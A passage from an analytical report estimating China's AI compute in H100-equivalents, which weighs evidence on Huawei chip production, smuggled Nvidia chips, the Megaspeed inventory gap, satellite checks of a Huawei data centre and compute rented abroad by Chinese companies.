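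Nearly all of Huawei's chips are probably in China. The company had planned to sell them worldwide, but Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that it shelved the plan.

The domestic total goes out of date quickly. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. The extra 257,000 chips would bring the domestic stock to 1.1 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's interval. Cottier and Bye assume a four-month lag between the sale of a chip and its use, so some of these chips would not have been running yet.

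According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. In ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei leads only among legally acquired chips, with 701,000 H100 equivalents to Nvidia's 441,000. Including smuggled chips roughly doubles Nvidia's total and puts it ahead of Huawei.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

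Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI blends two estimates, one from evidence of diversion outside China and one from evidence of resale inside it.

#### Diversion

The diversion estimate starts with a database of allegations from indictments and investigative reporting in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of that compute. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted servers worth $2.5 billion (about 141,000 H100e). The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore whose imports exceeded its known inventory by about 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e).

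Epoch AI then adjusts this total in two ways:

1. It reduces the total, because allegations can be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that the reporting as a whole is about 80% accurate.
2. It divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have detected. Its median guess is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10 to 80%.

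A simplified version, using the middle of each range, shows how much depends on the second step:

- 141,000 × 75% + 111,000 × 50% + 30,000 from smaller cases = 191,000 H100e
- 191,000 × 80% = 153,000 H100e
- 153,000 ÷ 25% = 612,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation, which draws values from the full ranges, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simplified version gives 191,000 if the detection rate is 80% and 1.5 million if it is 10%, so varying that assumption alone can produce almost the whole interval.

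The evidence for that rate is thin. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It set the rate higher than those for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. A note in the same report puts the upper limit of the rate at 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the low end of the simplified estimate to 255,000.

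Many cases of chip diversion probably go unreported. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, considers its tally of diverted chips almost certainly too low, because it covers six months of government records and includes only chips those records explicitly mention.

#### Resale

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors, which brings the total number of smuggled chips to 146,000.

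For 2025, the resale-based estimate allows for some much larger vendors between April and July, when the US government was blocking H20 sales. The Financial Times found that vendors sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in China in those months, and that one of them handled almost $400 million. Over both years, the resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

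#### Combining the two

Epoch AI averages the two simulations, with more weight on diversion because the indictments give specific quantities. The averaged interval is narrower than either original, and its low end of 290,000 is higher than both of theirs. The simulations share some cases and both depend on what reporters find, so their errors aren't independent enough to justify the narrower interval. A low end of about 200,000 would be safer. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is a stronger claim than an interval starting at 290,000 supports.

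### Other evidence on smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025, with a median of 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total includes about 25% more chips than these two estimates combined, but nearly 50% more compute.

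Most of that difference comes from the types of chip. Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which seems right, since the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times describe a trade in B200s. ChinaTalk also counted each of the CNAS chips as one H100e, although CNAS had assumed about a third were slower A100s. Correcting this would reduce ChinaTalk's smuggling total from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100e. If we use Epoch AI's median instead, the estimated stock of chips inside China rises from 1.8 to about 2.0 million H100e.

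The rough agreement between these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS method. The estimates are also sensitive to individual news stories. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Customs records offer a more independent test. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be twice as high, the same sum would buy about half as many.

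Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and these records cover servers in general. Epoch AI says only that the gap is "consistent with" smuggling. But if smuggled chips account for most of the gap, roughly 100,000 to 200,000 H100e moved through this one route, which would make the lowest estimates of total smuggling hard to believe.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

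According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Estimates of the chips inside China can depend heavily on unexplained differences like this gap of roughly 50,000 GPUs.

The 50,000-chip difference doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia's inventory missed. In the simplified diversion calculation, leaving out Megaspeed lowers the estimate from 612,000 to 434,000 H100e, and assuming all 50,000 chips reached China raises it to 790,000.

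Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company said in December 2025 that Nvidia, BIS and Malaysia's trade ministry had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has said it investigated and "debunked" the diversion claims. Singapore has confirmed a separate investigation into corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

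Several reports in November 2026 added evidence without accounting for the missing chips:

- Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed continued to import Nvidia hardware after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 per GPU, $787 million would buy some 23,000 chips. Some of them may already be in the 136,000, so an estimate shouldn't simply add them.
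- Megaspeed hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).
- Bloomberg found loan documents that place Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed and its founder, Alice Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that one Chinese company used a rack of 72 GB300 chips there as security for a loan, and that a second company described a GB200 server at the same site.

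The Shanghai documents are good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but the GB300 rack equals only about 180 H100e. The second company also listed 32 servers with H200s (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*), which would add 256 H100e at eight chips per server. Even if the GB200 server was a full rack, all the hardware in the documents would come to less than 1% of the compute missing from Megaspeed's inventory.

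The documents also don't show that the hardware came from Megaspeed. Stan reports that Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the rack, described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, said a few days later that it had shipped the rack to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). That fits the pattern in the customs data, but Megaspeed isn't the only buyer of Nvidia servers in Malaysia.

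ABC News' *Megaspeed distances itself from Chinese CEO* (2026) describes a newer accusation, made in December, that a Chinese electronics executive diverted servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. If prosecutors prove that case, analysts will have a reason to count more of the 50,000 chips as being in China. A census that matched serial numbers to buildings would be more useful, because it could show how many chips are missing now.

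### What China acquired in 2026

A forecast for 2026 expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. The total may turn out roughly right, but the forecast was wrong about where the chips would come from:

| Supply | Forecast share | Forecast (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
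|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 60% | 480,000 | About 70,000 to 100,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 200,000 | 880,000 from all Huawei production |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | 15% | 120,000 | No good estimate yet |

In March, Nvidia's chief executive said the company was starting to produce H200s for Chinese customers, according to a photo caption in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). In April, ChinaTalk still described the orders as "in regulatory limbo". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products before it stopped shipping in November. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that is about 70,000 to 100,000 chips, at most a fifth of the forecast.

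#### The memory bottleneck

The forecast expected few Huawei chips because China is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. China can make far more processors than it has HBM for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they used all their capacity for them.

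Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, because it found ways to use less HBM or get it elsewhere:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that China can make in large quantities |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
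| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI describes this mix as uncertain, though its total matches Huawei's own plans, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. 2027 may not bring a similar increase, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year. Further growth will then depend mainly on how fast CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can increase HBM production.

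If the forecast was right about smuggling, China will have acquired about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or 430,000 B300-equivalents. That is above the forecast's median but within its interval. Half of Huawei's new chips are 950PRs, which it designed for processing users' prompts, so a million H100e of this mixture will help Chinese developers train large models much less than 480,000 H200s would have.

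### Checking a site from space

Huawei's data centre complex at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few places where outsiders can check some of the domestic supply. Cottier and Bye estimate that the chips running there equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The calculation has four steps:

1. Satellite images show the cooling equipment on four buildings. Its type and size suggest that the buildings can support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
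2. Racks in the area are about 76% occupied, which reduces this to 216 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three buildings already running at 170 megawatts.
3. Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened suggest which chips are inside. The result is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.
4. At 0.76 H100e for a 910C and less than half of that for a 910B, the total is about 81,000 H100e.

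The images also help show when each building began operating. Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images, and cars parked outside. From these signs, it estimates that the first 19,000 H100e began operating in June 2025 and that the total reached 81,000 in August 2026. It expects the fourth building to bring the total to 104,000 by late December.

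This is strong evidence that Huawei has built a large AI data centre, but weaker evidence about the national total. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales to decide which chips were in the buildings, so only the electricity estimate is independent of the sales data. Horinger also holds only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold.

Cottier and Bye searched China's major data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of that size would hold about 250,000 H100e, so most of the domestic chips must be in smaller data centres, at unidentified sites, or not yet installed. Horinger's size therefore does little to narrow ChinaTalk's interval for domestic chips.

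Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American data centre of that name at 1,475,000 H100e, which is 18 times the figure for Horinger and about four-fifths of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in China.

### China's official figure

A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration gives an official total. A reader of ChinaTalk linked to it and quoted it as saying that China's AI compute had reached 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s, or 1,590 exaFLOP/s, by the end of 2025. (An exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second.) The quoted figure has no numerical precision attached, and without one it could mean very different numbers of chips:

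| Assumed precision | H100 peak speed (FLOP/s) | H100s needed for 1,590 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 trillion | 24 million |
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 1.6 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 0.8 million |

Chinese authorities sometimes use 32-bit figures. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a government target of 300 exaFLOP/s of national compute capacity in 2025, measured at 32 bits. Someone who compared the two figures directly might conclude that China had exceeded its target fivefold, but the figures may not measure the same thing.

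The most likely reading is 16-bit. A 32-bit reading is impossible because it would imply 24 million H100s, more than the roughly 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk cites as the world total. The 8-bit figure looks too low because legal imports and domestic chips alone come to nearly 1.4 million H100e, and analysts know more about those supplies than about smuggling.

At 16 bits, the official figure is 1.6 million, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but ChinaTalk's estimate was one reason for choosing 16 bits, so the agreement is only partly independent confirmation. The official figure also doesn't settle how many chips were smuggled, because it falls between ChinaTalk's totals without smuggled chips (1.4 million) and with them (1.8 million), and differs from each by less than the uncertainty in the data.

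### Where H100-equivalents mislead

The H100e is a reasonable starting point for estimating training capacity. But it doesn't include memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip runs a model for users.

The clearest case is the H20, whose memory is unusually fast for its arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. If each H20 were worth one H100 for that purpose, China's 1.5 million H20s would count as 1.5 million H100e instead of 224,000.

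For Huawei's chips, the error goes the other way. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because Huawei's software is unstable. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their H100e rating suggests.

Meituan's LongCat run gives a rough idea of how far domestic chips fall short of their ratings. Each of its domestic chips did about a fifth of the work of one of DeepSeek's H800s, while a 910B is rated at a third of an H800. Meituan therefore got about 60% of the performance that the rating implies. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends in large training runs. That makes each Ascend worth 0.25 to 0.31 H100e, also below the ratings of about 0.5 for the 950 series and 0.76 for the 910C.

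If we apply the 60% to all domestic chips and count each H20 as one H100 for serving, ChinaTalk's estimates change as follows:

| Supply | Rated compute (H100e) | Adjusted for training | Adjusted for serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 460,000 | 1.7 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 540,000 | 904,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 452,000 | 452,000 |
| Total | 1.8 million | 1.5 million | 3.1 million |

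These adjustments are crude, because one company's training run can't represent every Chinese chip and the serving column corrects only the H20. Even the training column is probably too high, because it includes H20s, which are poor at training, and smuggled chips that nobody could gather into one cluster. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, according to Epoch AI, while pre-training Kimi K3 would take about 5,000 GB300s for two months. Some restricted chips also go to buyers that don't develop frontier models. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports purchases by universities on a US blacklist.

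## Adding rented overseas compute to a national estimate

ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China amount to about 1.8 million H100e. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, probably around 1 million H100e in early 2026, for a total of about 2.8 million. The rented figure is the least certain part of that total, and some forecasts should leave it out.

### Estimates of rented compute

Cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and the US government may not know either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was still mapping these arrangements. Analysts therefore have to estimate this compute from reported deals or the total supply of chips.

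King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, uses both methods and gets a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The high figure is everything that Chinese companies could conceivably rent:

1. The leading chip designers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Leaving out sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute brings this to about 16 million.
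3. Subtracting the compute that American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, which the sales data groups together as "Other", reduces the figure to about 9 million.

Chinese companies could be renting 9 million H100e only if nobody else rented any of these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five American developers it tracks together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 9 million is only a theoretical maximum.

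The low figure is the sum of known rentals by Chinese companies, based mainly on press coverage. King thinks the true amount is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. That seems too low as a best guess, because it assumes reporters have found nearly every deal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, and customers like these don't announce their contracts. On the other hand, some reported deals cover chips that haven't arrived yet.

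ChinaTalk built its estimate from individual clusters. It gave each large project in Southeast Asia a range of possible sizes and did the same for rentals in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, partly based on tender documents. It then added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. A simulation that drew values from all these ranges produced a median of 1,026,000 H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

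ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's low figure, which is roughly what you would get if reporters had found two-thirds of the rented compute. That share is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The two estimates also rely on much of the same reporting, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

### How much depends on one cluster

ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Southeast Asia is the largest single item in these estimates. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) already listed ByteDance alongside OpenAI in explaining Oracle's growth. The forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 also tentatively estimated that the cluster would reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents, or 625,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e each.

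| Estimate of all rented compute | H100e | Share that a 625,000 H100e cluster would fill |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, low end | 600,000 | 104% |
| King, reported deals | 670,000 | 93% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1,026,000 | 61% |
| ChinaTalk, high end | 1,800,000 | 35% |
| King, everything available to rent | 9,000,000 | 7% |

If the cluster reaches that size, the two lowest estimates must be too low. King's low figure would leave only 45,000 H100e for all other Chinese customers combined, and two of Tencent's deals alone exceed that. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100e. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Tencent will also get access to 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, or about 15,000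 H100e.

However, 250,000 B300-equivalents was a forecast of the cluster's eventual size, and King and ChinaTalk were writing in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a data centre in Johor had 282,000 H100e in January 2026 and 584,000 by October. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips there, so the site isn't evidence about ByteDance, but it shows that a cluster of roughly the forecast size can exist in Johor and might have been less than half finished when the estimates came out. If ByteDance and Oracle had 300,000 H100e running in May, King's low figure would leave 370,000 for everyone else, which is much more reasonable.

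We can also add up the other deals that have a published size. Nscale, the British cloud company behind Tencent's Indonesian deal, reportedly has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers. Tencent's Japanese deal works out at $80,000 per B200, and at that price $3 billion would pay for about 37,500 B200s, or 85,000 H100e. This estimate is very rough, because a longer contract would cover fewer chips for the same money. Aolani Cloud's existing and planned chips for ByteDance in Malaysia come to about 86,000 H100e. Adding Tencent's chips in Japan brings the total to about 205,000 H100e.

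Adding the ByteDance–Oracle cluster at its full size gives about 830,000 H100e, between King's low figure and ChinaTalk's median. That total assumes every planned chip arrives, but it leaves out Alibaba and deals of unreported size. About 1 million H100e is therefore a reasonable central estimate for early 2026, with ChinaTalk's range around it. One cluster accounts for three-quarters of the compute in deals that analysts can size, so a reliable chip count for that cluster would improve the estimate more than several new reports of smaller deals would.

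### Why China's share can be 5%, 10% or 14%

Three published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute seem to conflict. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. In October 2026, it estimated from customs and production data that about 10% of the compute since 2022 had ended up in China. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e would be 14% of the 20 million that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

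Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates for every component and adds them up in the three ways:

| Component (H100e) | Located in China | Owned by Chinese companies, as Epoch AI counts it | Used by Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | 1.16 million |
| Chips from other Chinese makers | 0.20 million | Left out | 0.20 million |
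| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | Left out | 0.45 million |
| Rented abroad | Left out | Left out | 1.03 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.8 million |
| Share of 20 million | 9% | 6% | 14% |
| Published share | About 10% | Just over 5% | About an eighth |

The calculated shares are close to the published ones, so the three figures are compatible. ChinaTalk calls its total "about an eighth" of the world's compute, which is slightly too low.

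Counting chips by location or by ownership makes less difference than the published figures of 10% and 5% suggest. Chinese companies own nearly all the chips in China, including the smuggled ones, so a complete count by ownership would come to about 9%. Epoch AI's 5% is lower mainly because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's part of the total from the revenue Nvidia reports for China, which doesn't include smugglers' purchases.

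A complete ownership count would also include chips that Chinese companies own abroad. ChinaTalk's figure for rented compute covers some clusters that Chinese companies built, but it doesn't show how many of the chips there they own. Ownership can be hard to establish even for a single company. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing chips, has a complex ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. If Chinese investors control it, its chips in Malaysia are Chinese-owned as well as Chinese-used.

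The customs figure matches the other two less closely than it seems to, because it covers a longer period. The mismatch in server trade between Malaysia and China suggests that it may also include some smuggled chips.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million. Their combined total is slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to all companies in China combined. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the world's largest users of AI compute but own very little of their hardware, so counting only owned hardware would leave out almost all the compute they use. Leaving out rentals has a smaller effect on China's total, because Chinese companies own most of the compute they use.

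#### The range around 2.8 million

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total. This range is too wide because, as with the stock inside China, it adds up the low ends and the high ends of the components' intervals. If the components' errors were independent, the interval would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million. Smuggled and rented chips account for nearly all the uncertainty at the high end.

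#### How much renting adds

The percentage increase from renting also depends on how much compute China is assumed to have already. King writes that 670,000 H100e would increase China's compute by over 60%, and that ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million would increase it by at least 80%. Both percentages imply a starting stock of 1.1 to 1.3 million, which is about what Chinese companies own legally. If the starting stock is instead ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which includes smuggled chips, the increases are 37% and 56%.

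### Common counting errors

The error from mixing used and owned compute depends on the size of the host country's total. King finds that American cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100e. If Chinese companies rent 1 million of those, the United States uses 15 million and China uses 2.8 million, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. Counting the rented chips in the American total as well raises the ratio to 5.6 to 1. The error is small because the American total is so large, but it would be serious for a smaller host country such as Malaysia.

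#### Smuggled and rented chips

An estimate of China's total can also count the same chip twice, as both smuggled and rented. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented compute, so an analyst can add a rental figure to it if that figure covers only chips that are still abroad. An analyst who assumed that Megaspeed rents out every chip it imported, and then added a smuggling estimate that included the company's missing chips, would count up to 111,000 H100e twice. Of Megaspeed's chips, only those that Nvidia found at the company's sites belong in the rental figure.

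Some rented chips are inside China, such as the B300s in the disputed Moonshot records that Stan describes. If those records are right, the chips were both restricted and rented, but a national estimate should count them only once, among the smuggled chips.

#### Planned capacity

Plans can inflate an estimate much more than double counting does, as the almost thirtyfold gap between Aolani's planned and existing chips shows.

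Electricity figures are even easier to misuse. Caijing cites research showing that contracted data-centre capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. DayOne Nusajaya has about 1,200 H100e per megawatt. Applying that ratio to 2.3 gigawatts gives about 2.8 million H100e for one Malaysian state, nearly three times ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the compute Chinese companies rent worldwide. As an estimate of Chinese-rented compute in Johor, 2.8 million would be right only if developers had finished every building, filled it with recent AI chips and rented it to Chinese customers.

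#### Dates and units

ChinaTalk compared a Chinese total from April 2026 with a world total from the end of 2025. Those few months matter because the world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total 8-bit computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, or 27% a quarter. If the world total had grown to about 25 million by April 2026, China's share would be 11% instead of 14%. The true share is probably between the two, because ChinaTalk's figures for smuggled chips and some of its other inputs stop at the end of 2025.

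Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Dividing China's 2.8 million by 12 million gives 23%, but that compares chips China has acquired with chips that are already running.

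Unit errors can be just as large. The forecast for the ByteDance–Oracle cluster is 250,000 B300-equivalents, while King and ChinaTalk use H100e. Adding that figure to an H100e total without converting it would make the total 375,000 H100e too low, an error of more than a third of ChinaTalk's median for all rented compute. Conversion factors also vary slightly. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as 2.5 H100e, while the chip's 8-bit speed gives about 2.3, so the same 36,000 B200s can count as 90,000 or 83,000 H100e.

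Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so the 20 million leaves out the 200,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to smaller Chinese makers. This omission changes China's share by much less than one percentage point.

### The demand-side check

ChinaTalk published a second estimate the day after its chip count. The author tried to work out how many chips China needs for all the AI work it does, and also got 2.8 million H100e. According to ChinaTalk, the two authors didn't share their numbers until both had finished. The calculation goes:

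1. Running models for users takes 237,000 H100e working continuously. The largest item is business customers, at about 50,000.
2. Only about 55% of the installed chips for this work are busy at any moment, so it needs 431,000.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. At 80% utilisation for four months a year, that needs another 128,000.
4. The total is about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and 558,000 ÷ 20% gives 2.8 million.

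The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the answer by five. ChinaTalk based the 20% on conversations and on the range others have suggested. It considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible; 10% gives 5.6 million H100e and 30% gives 1.9 million. Almost any believable chip count would fall within that range. ChinaTalk says each percentage point changes the result by about 186,000 H100e, but this is an average over the whole range. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the result by about 500,000.

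The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips that are doing anything at a given moment, and its reasons for such a low share include training chips that sit idle between runs. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because steps 2 and 3 added them. To be consistent, the last step should start from the chips that are working at a given moment. That means 237,000 for serving users and an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year), or 271,000 in total:

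| Share of the fleet assumed to be working | ChinaTalk's method (558,000 ÷ share) | Counting idle chips once (271,000 ÷ share) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

With ChinaTalk's central assumption, the check then gives 1.4 million H100e, half the supply-side total. China could have more than that, since the 20% is still a guess and the estimates of demand could easily be too low. ChinaTalk is least confident about surveillance and military use, for which it allows 45,000 H100e. Its training figure also looks low for 2026. Moonshot's whole programme for Kimi K3 plausibly used the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s for a year, which would be nearly 30% of the training hours that ChinaTalk allows for the entire country.

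The two estimates also cover different chips. ChinaTalk describes its demand-side fleet as every chip China has purchased, which excludes rentals. The supply-side total includes them, so the comparable supply figure is the 1.8 million chips inside China, not the 2.8 million at which the two estimates appear to agree.

ChinaTalk's projections for the end of 2026 give another reason for doubt. If the work of serving users grew fivefold during the year, the rate at which ChinaTalk says global use has been growing, its method implies a Chinese fleet of about 11 million H100e. China probably acquired only about 1.1 million in 2026. So either demand grew much more slowly, or developers met it by using their chips more intensively and making their models more efficient. In the second case, a fixed 20% can't be used to convert demand into a number of chips.

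The agreement therefore only weakly supports ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million. The demand-side work is more useful for showing what the chips are used for, though it could properly test the figure if Chinese cloud companies published their chips' utilization rates.

### Choosing a count for a forecast

#### The next large model

A forecast of the next large Chinese model should start from the largest cluster that one developer can use, whether owned or leased. A count of owned chips would miss the leased clusters abroad that matter most. The national total of used compute isn't much help either, since much of it is too slow or too scattered for a large run.

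For ByteDance, that could be the cluster with Oracle. At its full forecast size, the cluster could do 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP if every chip worked on the same job for 90 days at 35% utilisation, three times the estimate for Grok 4. A fifteenth of the cluster's total would be 10^26 FLOP, more than anyone has credibly estimated for a Chinese model. So ByteDance has probably had only part of the cluster, used much of it for other work, or trained a model whose size it hasn't disclosed. The first two explanations deserve the most weight, so a forecast should assume that a small fraction of the cluster goes into any one run.

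#### Serving users

For serving users, the right measure is used compute, adjusted for memory speed. Counting each H20 as one H100 raises the stock inside China to about 3.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and rented chips bring the total to 4.1 million. This total probably understates how much the rented chips add, because many are newer Blackwells. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so H100e understates how much newer hardware has improved at this work.

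Chinese companies can't freely send private data abroad, so a forecast for users in China should rely mostly on the 3.1 million and treat the rented chips as capacity for foreign customers. Moving some training abroad can still help users in China by freeing chips at home.

#### A crisis that cuts off access abroad

If Chinese companies lost access to every chip outside China, only compute located in China would remain. Owning servers abroad wouldn't protect access, because a Chinese company's servers in Johor would still be under Malaysian control. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, but a provider can cut off a tenant at any point in the lease.

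On ChinaTalk's figures, losing the overseas chips would cut China's compute from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, or by 36%. The cut is about 41% if Chinese-made chips are counted for less because they perform worse in training. The immediate effect on training would be larger still, because companies use their overseas chips for training more than they use the ones in China.

The early-2026 figure is too low for a crisis that began now. China probably acquired roughly 1.1 million more H100e during the year, which would bring the total inside the country to about 2.9 million, although most of the new chips are Huawei's and some aren't running yet. Smuggled chips would also be less dependable, because Nvidia doesn't service them and a cut-off would make spare parts harder to find.

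Chinese companies seem worried about losing access to overseas compute. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three people familiar with the matter, who said in November that companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad before Washington tightened the rules. Any deals they signed would raise the estimate of how much compute Chinese companies use, but not how much China could rely on in a crisis.

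## Revising the estimate when export rules change

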